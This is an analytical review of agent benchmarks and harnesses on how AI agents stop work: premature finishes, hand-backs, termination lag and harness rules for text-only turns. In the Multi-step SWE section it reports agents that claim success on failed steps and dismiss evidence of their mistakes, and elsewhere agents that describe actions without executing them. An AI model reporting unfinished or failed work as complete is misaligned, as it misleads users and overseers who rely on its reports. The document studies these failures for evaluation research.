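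The model learns from these judgements through GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for the same situation and reinforces those that score better than the others. Some rewards depend on a whole conversation, and others on how well the model continues from an intermediate milestone. For rewards on a single turn, the pipeline restores a saved conversation and database, and the model proposes speech, tool calls or both. Automatic checks score its choice of tool, the arguments, any unauthorised changes to the database and the quality of the reply. To score a complete conversation, the evaluator relies on the recorded calls and database changes, so the agent can't earn credit for an action just by describing it.

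This goes further than telling a model to keep quiet, because it rewards the model for speaking and acting in the same turn. But the labels apply only to turns that contain a tool call, and they cover whether speech should accompany that call. If the agent said it would search for flights and then called no tool, only another check, such as the one on tool choice, could lower its reward. Alibaba also doesn't define "premature promises". In context, the phrase may mean promising a result too soon, rather than announcing an action without taking it.

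The results don't isolate the effect of the labels either, because the new model and its predecessor differ in several parts of their training. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* acknowledges that only controlled experiments could attribute the changes in results to particular parts. Overall task success rose from 78.4% to 82.0% on Alibaba's adaptation of τ-Voice, a benchmark of spoken customer-service tasks. On Full-Duplex-Bench v3.0, which tests tool use and turn-taking in speech, the filler rate fell from 75.9% to 29.6%, but the first-attempt success rate also fell, from 57% to 54%. Alibaba does not report how often either version promised an action and then failed to call the tool. Coding agents also work under different conditions, since a voice agent can talk while a tool runs and its user is there to notice if nothing happens.

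## Waiting for an answer: GPT-5 on NL2Repo-Bench

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 says the model occasionally deferred to the user in Cursor's tests, but gives no rate. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, measured something similar with no user present. In 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 stopped without signalling that it had finished.

### A library from a single document

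The benchmark tests whether an agent can write an entire Python library. Each of its 104 tasks starts with a workspace containing only a specification, which averages about 18,800 tokens. The specification describes the project's purpose, the packages and directory layout it needs, and the functions and classes that the tests use. Annotators wrote these documents from open-source libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines, using a script that listed every function and class so they wouldn't miss any. The agent sees neither the original code nor its tests.

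The agent receives one instruction at the start and no human reply after that. There is no limit on the number of turns it can take. When the run ends, the researchers run the original project's tests on whatever is in the workspace, and the score is the average share of tests that pass. An incomplete library can therefore earn partial credit, whether or not the agent said it was done.

Most of the models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness that gives them a shell, a file editor, a task list and several other tools. An agent calls one of these tools, "finish", to signal that the task is complete. Evaluators can use these calls to identify the agents that explicitly claimed to be done, which an ordinary closing message doesn't let them do.

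### Early termination and non-finish

The researchers define two ways of leaving a library incomplete:

- **Early termination:** the agent calls the finish tool, claiming that the task is done, after fewer than 100 interaction turns.
- **Non-finish:** the agent never calls the finish tool. The session ends because the agent halts to wait for user input, such as a clarification or confirmation, or because it reaches a system timeout.

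A run can't be both, and a run in which the agent calls the finish tool after 100 turns or more is neither.

| Model | Non-finish | Early termination | Average turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.9% | 0% | 180.7 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 13.4% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 46.2% | 49.0% | 70.2 | 13.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in OpenHands, averaged 181.6 turns and scored 39.9%.

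GPT-5 averaged 34.3 tool calls per task in this benchmark, less than half its number of turns, and the ratio is similar for the other models. The benchmark probably counts each call and its result as separate turns. If so, the limit of 100 turns corresponds to a little under 50 tool calls.

Early termination is meant to capture premature finishes, but its definition depends only on the length of the run. An agent that correctly built a small library in 90 turns would count as terminating early. This can't have happened often, since GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking each passed all the tests on only one task.

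Non-finish is harder to interpret. It is meant to identify agents that hand work back to the user, but it shows only that the agent never called one particular tool.

### Was GPT-5 waiting for permission?

The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is "aligned more towards collaborative assistance than autonomous execution". Their example is a message in which the agent, having set up the project's structure, asks whether to proceed. This conclusion is consistent with Cursor's experience with GPT-5 and with the idea that training on conversations teaches a model to end its turn and wait for the user. But the researchers don't report how many of GPT-5's runs ended with a question, and runs that ended in other ways would have produced the same figure.

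GPT-5 may, for instance, have written the whole library and then reported this in an ordinary message. A successful run normally ends this way in OpenAI's own Codex CLI, but OpenHands would count it as a non-finish. On average, GPT-5 called the file editor about 18 times and the shell about 11 times per task. This is far more than an agent needs to set up a directory structure, and it might be enough for a first draft of a small library. These counts are consistent with a typical run stopping halfway with a question or ending with a complete but faulty draft and a summary.

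Timeouts probably ended few of GPT-5's runs. Its longest run took 165 turns, while one DeepSeek-V3.1 run took 990. But the timeout presumably depends on elapsed time, so slow responses could still have triggered it.

The results for Qwen3-Thinking also make the collaborative reading less certain. The researchers treat this model as the opposite of GPT-5, suggesting that it finishes with too much confidence because its internal reasoning convinces it that it has already checked its code. Yet it also failed to call the finish tool in 46.2% of tasks. If non-finish were a sign of a collaborative model, Qwen3-Thinking would be collaborative in nearly half of its runs and overconfident in most of the others. Non-finish more likely has different causes in different models, or several causes in the same one.

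GPT-5's non-finish rate of 84.5% doesn't fit a total of 104 runs, since 87 runs would be 83.7% and 88 would be 84.6%. The other two models' rates do fit that total (49.0% is 51 runs, for example, and 1.9% is two). The only total up to 104 that fits both of GPT-5's figures is 97, with 82 non-finishes and 13 early terminations. Seven runs therefore seem to be missing from the calculation, perhaps because they crashed. Including them would make little difference. GPT-5's non-finish rate over 104 tasks would be 79% if it called the finish tool in all seven, and 86% if it did so in none of them.

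The tool counts confirm that GPT-5 rarely called the finish tool. In the entire benchmark, it made only 42 calls to tools other than the file editor, the shell and the task list. Even if all 42 were calls to "finish", at least 55 of the 97 runs ended without one.

(One passage in the paper gives 13.4% as the share of tasks in which GPT-5 halted and waited for confirmation. By the paper's own definitions, that is the share in which it called the finish tool early. The same discussion describes GPT-5 as the model with the fewest turns, although Qwen3-Thinking had fewer.)

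GPT-5 ran only in OpenHands, so its high rate may partly reflect the harness. The researchers argue that the harness matters little, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in OpenHands, Cursor's command-line agent and Claude Code. But the closely related Claude Sonnet 4 failed to call the finish tool in only two runs, and a model that almost never stops on a message without a tool call is hardly affected by how the harness treats such messages. For GPT-5, that treatment could decide most runs. The harness did matter for Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had to move to Cursor's agent because it kept getting stuck in a loop in OpenHands.

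It is also unclear how much stopping lowered GPT-5's score. DeepSeek-V3.1 took more than twice as many turns but scored about the same as GPT-5, both overall (22.2%) and on easy, medium and hard tasks. GPT-5 evidently achieved more per turn, and might have scored much higher if it had continued. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance rose steadily as the researchers raised its limit from 50 to 200 rounds. But more rounds would not have helped GPT-5 if it had already written everything it thought the specification required.

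The benchmark shows that GPT-5 usually stopped without calling the finish tool. It is plausible that GPT-5 usually stopped to ask for permission, but the benchmark did not measure this. Two further steps would settle most of the question. Someone could read the last message of each of the 82 runs and count those that ask a question or announce a next step. The researchers could also repeat the runs with an automatic reply telling GPT-5 to continue, as some evaluation software does, and see whether the libraries improve.

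### Newer models on the same tasks

Scores on the benchmark have risen considerably since 2025. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists scores of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.1 for GPT-5.5 and 33.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If these figures are average test pass rates, as in the original paper, GPT-5.5 passes about twice as many tests as GPT-5 did.

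A team at Meta ran 13 newer models on the 104 tasks to compare them with its own benchmark, which also asks for whole projects. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, used a simple harness with a "submit" tool, which plays the same role as "finish", and counted only the tasks on which a model passed every test. (The first authors of the two benchmarks share a surname but are different people.)

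| Model | Tasks fully solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.1% | 82.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.2% | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.5% | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.7% | 166.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.7% | 73.7 |

These results show how quickly the 100-turn limit became outdated. GPT-5.5 took the fewest turns of all 13 models, yet it solved more tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which took about five times as many turns. The two papers may count turns differently, but even if one turn in the Meta study equals two in the original, GPT-5.5's average run would still be under 100 turns and count as an early termination. A short run could be a warning sign in 2025, when the best models needed about 180 turns, but newer models can do more in each turn.

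Claude Opus 5 passes about three-quarters of the tests but completes fewer than a quarter of the libraries. *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor benchmark with 150 tasks and a median project size of 74,000 lines. It points out that an all-or-nothing score doesn't show how much of a library works, and that a test pass rate can overstate it.

Ding and colleagues suspect that many of the original tasks are effectively unsolvable. Every model they tested solved a larger share of tasks on their own benchmark, even though its tasks come from larger projects. They suggest that the older specifications omit some requirements and that some tests are too strict. The older benchmark uses each project's own test suite, which may depend on internal details that a correct reimplementation need not copy. If so, an agent could implement everything in the specification before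 calling the finish tool and still fail.

The Meta study doesn't report how often models stopped without calling the submit tool, so it can't show whether GPT-5's successors still hand back unfinished work on these tasks. The ICML 2026 version of *NL2Repo-Bench* still lists premature termination as a failure mode, but it also still gives about 40% as the best score, so it presumably describes 2025 models. The recent guides to GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 also warn about early stopping but give no rates.

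### Agents that report success and stop

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides newer evidence on how failing agents stop, using longer tasks. It tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. Each step is a full engineering request, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from version 5.3 to 5.4, with a time budget of two to four hours. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one, and a separate program, the verifier, grades the result, mostly with tests the agent can't see. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts.

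Few of the failures came from a lack of time. 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the allowed time, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused.

To find out why the agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues drew a sample of 2,157 steps, with 140 to 143 failed steps and 91 to 100 passed ones for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agent's last messages in each, without knowing which model had written them or whether the step had passed. Using a fixed rubric, it then assigned one of four labels. After weighting for the number of steps each model failed, the failed steps divide as follows:

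| How the agent ended the step | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming | 52% |
| Named a failing check, a missing feature or another unresolved problem | 26% |
| Gave no final report | 19% |
| Cited the time budget as a reason for stopping | 3% |

The reports of success on failed steps count as premature finishes. Agents that named a problem and stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left. If they could have used that time to fix the problem, stopping counts as handing the work back. By this classification, premature finishes were about twice as common as this kind of hand-back.

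As a check, Zeng and colleagues had 209 of the steps labelled again independently. The labels agreed in 94.5% of comparisons, and Cohen's kappa was 0.90. Kappa corrects the observed agreement *p*ₒ for the agreement *p*ₑ that one would expect by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.90 shows that the labelling is consistent, but checking whether the labels are correct would require a comparison with human judgements, which the study does not report.

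No label covers an agent that ends by announcing its next step or asking for permission. Such an ending might count as an unresolved problem or a missing report, so the results don't prove that waiting has disappeared. Those two labels cover 45% of failed steps, so waiting can account for at most that share. The true share is probably far lower, since some of the missing reports must come from runs that reached the time limit.

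An agent's report of success was weak evidence that a step had passed. Agents reported success without qualification in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Overall, 65% of steps failed. Out of 100 typical steps, about 34 would be failures reported as successes (52% of 65), and about 26 would be successes reported as such (73% of 35). Of those 60 reports, 57% would be wrong, so someone who read only the final message would do hardly better than someone who assumed a 65% chance of failure for every step.

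Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were the most candid models, naming problems in 68% and 52% of their failed steps. No other model did so in more than 37%. Naming a problem makes an unfinished step easier for the user to notice, but these two models, like the others, still stopped with time left and the work undone.

Zeng and colleagues compared sessions from the same model on the same step and found that passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long (a median ratio of 1.05). This suggests that agents stop when they judge the work complete, and that they are often wrong. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout engine that passed every public test but miscalculated the size of floating elements. Two public tests and 22 hidden tests covered floating elements.

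If an agent misreads a specification, the tests it writes will usually contain the same mistake. Passing runs used an independent check more often than failing runs did. On a task about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. Such a check isn't always available. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) contrasts NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent has only a written specification, with ProgramBench, where it can run the original program and compare its own program's output with the original's.

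Sometimes the agent had evidence of the mistake and dismissed it. While DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a library for point-cloud data, its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. The agent accepted this because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

### Agents that continue after a correct fix

On shorter tasks, agents often have the opposite problem. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long agents keep working after they have solved a SWE-bench task. They saved the agent's patch after every step and ran SWE-bench's official tests on each distinct patch only after the run, so the measurement couldn't influence the agent.

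If a run has *S* steps and *F* is the first step at which the patch passes, the termination lag is *S* − *F*. Dividing this by *S* gives the share of the run that came after the solution:

| Model, on SWE-bench Verified | Median lag in steps | Median share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |

These figures cover only runs that ended with a correct patch. In the settings that Cim and colleagues break down, agents spent 48 to 63% of the extra steps on checks such as running tests, and another 15 to 29% on reading files and searching the code. Some of this work is justified, because the agent can't see the official tests and has to check the patch itself.

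The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Termination lag is defined only for runs that reach a correct patch and can never be negative, so it can't reveal an agent that stops too soon. Zeng and colleagues' analysis of final reports concentrates on failed steps, where such agents would appear. In both studies, the agent has to decide when to stop without seeing the tests that determine its score. An agent that stops once it is satisfied with its own checks will stop late if its first fix was right and early if its checks missed something. Task size also matters. Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the SWE-bench Verified runs that reached a solution, but a first edit is unlikely to be enough for a request that takes hours.

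A blanket instruction to keep going would therefore have mixed effects. It could help an agent that has named a failing check and stopped, or one that is waiting for permission it doesn't need. An agent that believes it has finished has little reason to continue, unless the instruction also leads it to a better check. If an agent has already found the right fix, more steps use more compute and add some risk of breaking it. Cim and colleagues found that in 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and ended with an incorrect one.

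## How evaluation software answers a turn without a tool call: OpenHands and Inspect

In NL2Repo-Bench, GPT-5 rarely signalled that it had finished, and agents that stopped to wait got no reply. Other evaluations send an automatic reply, so stopping to wait may use up a turn instead of ending the run.

Suppose the agent in the leap-day example has made a wrong edit before it produces response B, the announcement without a tool call. If the harness ends the run there, SWE-bench marks the issue as unresolved. If the harness tells the agent to continue, the agent may run the tests, see the failure and correct its edit, in which case SWE-bench marks the issue as resolved. If the original edit was right, SWE-bench marks the issue as resolved with either harness.

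### OpenHands: a simulated user

OpenHands, the harness behind most of the NL2Repo-Bench results, classifies each model response as a type of action. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of an agent whose code checks whether the response is a command to finish, a shell command, Python code or a browser action, and treats anything else as a message. "I'll run the tests now", "Should I run the tests?" and a closing summary therefore all count as messages. At each step, the default agent can either execute code or talk to the user, for example to ask for confirmation, so a message is not an error.

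During an evaluation there is no user, so OpenHands simulates one. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, a guide for developers who want to add a benchmark, describes the loop:

1. The agent receives the task and produces an action.
2. If the action is executable, the runtime (the sandbox with the shell and the project files) executes it and returns the output.
3. If the action is not executable, which usually means that it is a message, the harness calls a function that returns a simulated user's reply.
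4. The agent receives the output or the reply and produces its next action. The loop continues until the task is complete or the agent reaches the iteration limit.

Each benchmark supplies its own reply function. The SWE-bench function returns fixed instructions to continue with whatever approach the agent finds suitable. Under these instructions, an agent that thinks it has solved the task should send its answer in a message and then run the command "exit". The instructions end with "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP".

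The function also counts the user messages in the history. Once there are two, it adds that the agent can run "exit" if it wants to give up. According to a comment in the code, this happens when the agent has tried to talk to the user three times. But if the original task counts as a user message, the agent gets this option at the second attempt. The attempts don't have to be consecutive, so an agent that stops at step 5 and again at step 70 still gets it.

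These rules make the logs harder to interpret. An agent that gives up runs the same command as one that believes it has succeeded. An agent that follows the instructions exactly, sending its answer in one response and running "exit" in the next, also triggers an automatic reply between the two. Counting these replies would therefore overstate how often agents stopped too early.

The reply also contains no information about the task. If the agent asks which of two date formats the parser should accept, the simulated user tells it to continue, and it has to guess. From then on, the agent's prompt includes an order never to ask for help. This is in effect a persistence instruction that only agents that have already stopped receive. (The guide's sample configuration names models from 2023 and 2024, so OpenHands' current benchmarks may use different wording.)

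### Inspect: a message that asks the model to continue or submit

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its standard agent works in a loop until the model calls a tool named "submit", which plays the same role as "finish" in OpenHands. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* gives two reasons for this design. An explicit submission lets an evaluator allow several attempts at a task, and it prevents a run from ending by accident when a model says it will call a tool but doesn't. Some models even talk about calling the submit tool without doing so, which leaves their finished work unsubmitted.

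UK AISI describes a missing tool call as "typically an oversight" and says the model only needs encouragement. By default, Inspect responds with a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", followed by a request to call the submit tool if the model believes it has completed the task. Unlike OpenHands' reply, the message doesn't forbid questions or offer a way to give up. A model that kept answering with only text would keep receiving this message until the run reached a limit, for example on tokens or time, or filled the context window.

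Evaluators can reverse how Inspect treats a text-only turn by switching off the submit tool. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* reference page, an agent without this tool terminates as soon as it fails to make a tool call. The sample loop in UK AISI's *Custom Agents* also stops at the first response without a call, and the institute lists urging the model to continue as an optional addition. Two Inspect evaluations with the same model and tasks can therefore treat response B in opposite ways if only one has the submit tool switched off.

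Evaluators can also replace the default message with their own function, which can end the run, continue it without a message or supply a different message. Inspect calls this function on every pass through the loop and adds any message it returns, even if the model has just made a tool call. UK AISI therefore warns evaluators to make the function check whether a tool call is missing. Without this check, the function would insert a user message after every tool result. Anthropic describes that pattern as a common reason for Claude to end its turn with an empty response, so omitting the check could cause the kind of stop the function is meant to fix.

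Inspect's default prompt may have a similar effect. It includes an instruction to reason before acting, "describing what tool calls you are going to use". OpenAI told developers to remove such instructions from prompts for its early Codex models because they could make the model stop. Inspect's own prompt may therefore cause some of the text-only turns that its continue message repairs, although UK AISI gives no figures for how many.

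### SWE-agent: an error that demands a tool call

Some harnesses treat a response without an action as a formatting error. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, sends the error back to the model and asks for a new response. According to a guide on DEV Community, if the model fails three times in a row, SWE-agent stops and submits whatever changes the project contains. In the leap-day example, it would submit the untested edit, which SWE-bench would grade like any other patch.

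A smaller harness from the same project, mini-SWE-agent, has stricter rules for ending a run. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes its first version, which had no separate tool calls. Every response had to contain reasoning and exactly one block of shell code with one command. The run ended only when it reached a cost or step limit or when a command printed a completion marker, so text alone could not end it.

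This format changes which outputs count as announcements. If the agent wrote "Run pytest to check the fix" and put the command in a shell block, the harness would execute it, even if the command was only advice to the user. If commands had to go through a separate tool, the same response would be a hand-back because it contains no tool call.

Later versions of mini-SWE-agent use a separate shell tool. In a copy of the prompt templates, *08 miniswe scaffold*, a model that responds without a valid call receives a "Tool call error" message with the rule that every response must use the shell tool at least once. EvalScope's *swe bench verified agentic*, a third-party setup for SWE-bench Verified, offers both formats. It uses tool calls by default, as mini-SWE-agent does, and marked blocks of text for models that can't make such calls. Two models on the same benchmark may therefore have different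 opportunities to describe a command without executing it.

### Gemini CLI: a second model as judge

An interactive product can't tell the agent to continue after every text-only turn, since the user may want to answer a question. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has a next-speaker check that tries to work out whether the model or the user should act next. According to *GEMINI-CLI Settings Parameter Details* (Weaxs, 2025), the model should continue if the last entry in the conversation is a tool result or an empty model message. Otherwise, the program uses a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash by default, to decide.

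A judge of this kind could let the agent continue after "I'll run the tests now" but wait for the user after "Should I delete the database?" OpenHands and Inspect each send their fixed reply in both cases. But the check needs an extra model call, and the judge can be wrong. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* now lists the check as off by default, but an earlier version of the page had it on. Google doesn't explain the change there.

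Gemini CLI also has a retry that sends the model the text "System: Please continue." when the model's output stream is invalid, for example because it is empty or malformed. Response B is valid output, so it wouldn't trigger this retry. Google's developers limited the retry to Gemini 2 models in early 2026, and it never runs twice in a row. When Gemini 3 returns an invalid stream, the program reports the problem instead of sending the message. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* still mention changes to "retry nudge prompts" in September 2026.

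The table shows how each harness handles response B.

| Harness and setting | What happens after response B |
|---|---|
| Inspect without the submit tool | The run ends, and the benchmark grades the untested edit |
| Inspect with the submit tool | The model receives a message telling it to continue or submit |
| OpenHands on SWE-bench | A simulated user tells the agent to continue and never to ask for help |
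| SWE-agent | The model receives an error; after three failures, the harness submits the edit |
| mini-SWE-agent with tool calls | The model receives an error, and the run continues until it submits or reaches a limit |
| Gemini CLI with default settings | The agent waits for the user |

### How much a continue message can change a score

None of these organisations reports how often models stop in this way. An invented example shows how much the answer could matter. Suppose that every run needs 80 turns and that each turn has a probability *p* of being an unexecuted announcement. Suppose also that a continue message gets the agent working again with probability *r*, and that an announcement otherwise ends the run. If the turns are independent, the share of runs that reach turn *n* without ending early is

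*S*(*n*) = (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and no continue messages (*r* = 0), the share of runs that don't end early is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If continue messages work nine times in ten (*r* = 0.9), the risk per turn falls to 0.1%, and the share rises to 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%. If agents solve 60% of the tasks when they aren't interrupted and none when a run ends early, the same model would score about 27% in a harness without continue messages and 55% in one with them.

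The second harness would send an average of about 0.77 continue messages per run, so the extra turns would add little to the cost of the evaluation. Yet more than half of the surviving runs would have needed at least one message. The gap is even wider for longer runs. At 250 steps, the maximum in EvalScope's setup, 8% of runs would survive without continue messages and 78% with them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one run in ten has a 10% risk on every turn and the others have none, the average risk at the start is still 1%. But about 90% of runs would then finish without continue messages, and adding the messages would raise the share only to about 94%. The example also counts every run that ends early as a failure, although an agent that stops after a correct edit still passes SWE-bench's tests. The effect on a real benchmark could therefore be much smaller,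 and estimating it would require the number of text-only turns in each run.

### What continue messages hide

A score obtained with continue messages measures how well the model works when somebody keeps prompting it. That is reasonable for testing whether the model can repair code, but it poorly predicts how the model will behave in a product that stops at the first text-only turn. The Cursor users who had to type "please, go ahead" were doing by hand what OpenHands and Inspect do automatically, and they could not learn from a benchmark score how often they would need to.

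The opposite choice also distorts the comparison between models. If a harness ends the run at the first text-only turn, a model that tends to announce its actions will score badly even if it is the better programmer. A developer could fix this with a few lines of harness code, but might choose a different model because of the score.

The agent also gets the same fixed reply whether it stopped to announce an action, ask a necessary question or give a correct final report. In the last case, telling the agent to continue gives it a reason to change code that already works. Cim and colleagues found that agents sometimes break a correct patch by continuing to work, but they didn't test whether telling them to continue makes this more likely.

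Retries can also hide technical faults. If the server returns an empty response and the harness repeats the request successfully, the final score doesn't show the fault. Good First Issue's *Improve diagnostics and error handling for malformed streaming responses* (March 2026) said that Gemini CLI handled some malformed responses too quietly, which could hide failures. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini CLI 0.55.1* (2026) lists clearer error details for empty or invalid responses among the changes. These details help distinguish a model that stopped from a response that never arrived properly.

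### The cost of requiring a call on every turn

A harness that requires a tool call prevents text from ending the run, but this can affect the model's work. The planning reminder in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* warns that making "function calls only" can impair the model's ability to solve the problem, and explicit planning raised GPT-4.1's pass rate by 4% in OpenAI's tests. The warning is about calls without text, so a harness can still require a call if the model also writes out its reasoning. The first version of mini-SWE-agent required both reasoning and a command in every response.

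A more serious problem is that the agent can't ask a question or report that it is blocked. If the task is ambiguous, it has to guess. Harness designers can avoid this by making the question a tool call, as with the tool OpenAI describes for GPT-6.2. In an automated evaluation, however, somebody still has to write the answers or simulate a user who knows them.

The rule can also make a stalled agent harder to detect. An agent with nothing useful to run can satisfy it by listing a directory or printing a sentence with `echo`. The log then contains a valid tool call, so a count of text-only turns leaves that turn out. When the agent omits the call, the error message and the repeated response use tokens and usually count towards the run's limits.

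### What a benchmark should publish

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the harness's rule for text-only turns, the exact wording of any automatic reply and the maximum number of replies. Three counts would then show how much the rule mattered:

- **Text-only turns**, as a share of all model responses and as the number of runs that contain at least one. The two figures together would help to show whether the problem is spread evenly or concentrated in a few runs.
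- **Continue messages and format errors sent**, with the share that the agent followed with a tool call. This would give an estimate of *r*, though a call is only a sign that the agent resumed work, since the command may be useless.
- **Runs ended by text**, separately from runs that ended with a submission, an explicit decision to give up, a limit or a technical error. The benchmark should also give the share of these runs that passed its tests.

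The count of text-only turns must exclude ordinary final reports, or at least list them separately, because in a harness without a submit tool every successful run normally ends with text. A person or a model therefore has to classify the messages before the count can be used to estimate *p*. The most direct way to measure the effect of continue messages would be to run the same tasks with and without them and publish both scores.

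Much of the necessary data already exists. Inspect's transcripts include every model call and tool call, and evaluators can add their own entries, for example each time a function sends a continue message. According to UK AISI, each model call is also labeled with its origin, which separates the agent's turns from calls made by tools or scorers. In OpenHands, the event history contains the simulated user's replies. But the success rates and average costs in the results tables of Wang and colleagues' paper are not enough to work out how often an agent needed a reply.

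Some of this would take little code. Docs.rs' *harn-vm 0.6.1*, a small open-source harness, counts consecutive text-only turns and nudges the agent after each. When the count exceeds a set maximum, it ends the run with the status "stuck". An evaluator can then find these runs without reading every transcript, but would still need a separate count to find runs in which the agent stopped several times and recovered each time.

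## Comparing stated intentions with executed calls: labels on agent transcripts

Telling unexecuted announcements apart from questions and final reports requires reading the transcripts. Several recent studies have a language model read them, but few ask it directly whether the agent did what it said it would do.

### The omission label

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included this question in *When Agents Look the Same*, a study of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. (They are a different group from the one that collected false work reports.) Two agents that solve the same task will make many of the same calls because the task requires them. Signs of copying should therefore appear in what the task leaves open, such as phrasing, extra checks, typical mistakes and how well an agent's words match its calls.

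Yang and colleagues studied 18 models from eight companies on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and τ²-bench, with 50 tasks each for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In each task, the agent talks to a customer and uses tools to look up and change bookings, orders or phone lines. The researchers compared every model with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model first sorts each piece of an agent's output into one of five stages: identifying the customer, asking for missing details, executing the request, asking for confirmation and reporting the result. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads what two agents wrote in the same stage, including their private reasoning and the neighbouring tool calls. For each agent, it decides whether the text declares a tool call, for example with "I will query...", and then chooses a label. Applied to an agent that is working on the leap-day bug, the labels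 would mean the following:

| Label | What the agent writes | What it executes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | "I'll run the date tests." | The date tests |
| Tool mismatch | "I'll run the date tests." | A text search |
| Parameter mismatch | "I'll run the date tests." | The tests for another module |
| Omission | "I'll run the date tests." | Nothing |
| Hallucinated action | Nothing about a call | A call that the conversation doesn't explain |

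An agent that declares nothing and executes nothing also counts as consistent. A "hallucinated action" is a call the agent executed without announcing it, so it is almost the opposite of an execution hallucination.

Under its instructions, the judge should find an omission only if the agent never makes the declared call in the entire turn. The judge should treat a delay as normal if the agent continues to reason before making the call, or announces a second call before making the first and then executes both in order. An unannounced call isn't an anomaly if its purpose is clear from earlier in the conversation.

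A turn here is a customer's message and everything the agent produces in response. The label therefore covers more than announcements the agent never carries out. If the agent says "I'll look up your order", stops, and looks it up only after the customer replies "OK", the judge should record an omission, although the call was only late. An agent that plans a lookup in its private reasoning, then sensibly drops the plan because it already has the information, would get the same label. The instructions make no exception for conditional promises, so an agent might also get the label for writing "I'll cancel the booking once you confirm", which is often the right thing to say in customer service.

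Sorting the text by stage may cause further errors, because the judge sees the calls next to each piece of text but not necessarily the whole turn. If an agent announces a call while asking for details and makes it several steps later, the judge may not see it.

Yang and colleagues don't publish how often each label occurred. The labels only contribute to a score from 1 to 5 for how similarly two agents connect words and calls. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 3.72, GPT-5 3.17 and Qwen3-30B 2.76. These scores don't measure how often an agent announces a call without making it, because the judge gives a high score both when two agents are consistent and when they show the same anomaly. A low score could mean that either agent omits calls, or only that they reason in different styles.

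One published example resembles a hand-back. In a phone-support task, GPT-5 told the customer to run tools that only the agent could use, while Claude and Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave instructions for the customer's actual device. The judge scored GPT-5's similarity to Claude at 1.50 and Kimi K2's at about 3.75. None of the five labels describes GPT-5's mistake well, because GPT-5 recommended tool calls to the customer and didn't declare any of its own.

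### Whether distillation passes the habit on

If a teacher model's transcripts contain turns that end by promising an action, a student trained on them might learn to do the same. Yang and colleagues tested more generally whether habits transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared the student with Claude and with DeepSeek R1, whose transcripts they had not used.

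| Similarity of the student | To Claude, before and after | To DeepSeek R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call patterns (0 to 1) | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Verbal patterns (1 to 5) | 2.03 → 3.39 | 2.00 → 2.81 |

The measure of tool-call patterns averages three scores of how similar two agents are. The first is how often they make the same choice about optional tools (those that some but not all successful models used on a task). The second compares habits such as reading a record before or after changing it, and the third compares how the agents reuse the result of one call in the next. After training, the student was closer to its teacher and further from the control, which is good evidence that it had picked up some of Claude's habits.

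This experiment doesn't provide evidence about omissions. The tool-call measure uses only executed calls, so it can't record omitted ones. The omission label belongs to the verbal measure, which rose towards both models, probably in part because the student had become more fluent at the task. The study also doesn't report separate scores for words and calls in this experiment. It remains plausible that distillation passes on unexecuted announcements, but testing this would require counting them in the teacher's transcripts and in the student's runs before and after training.

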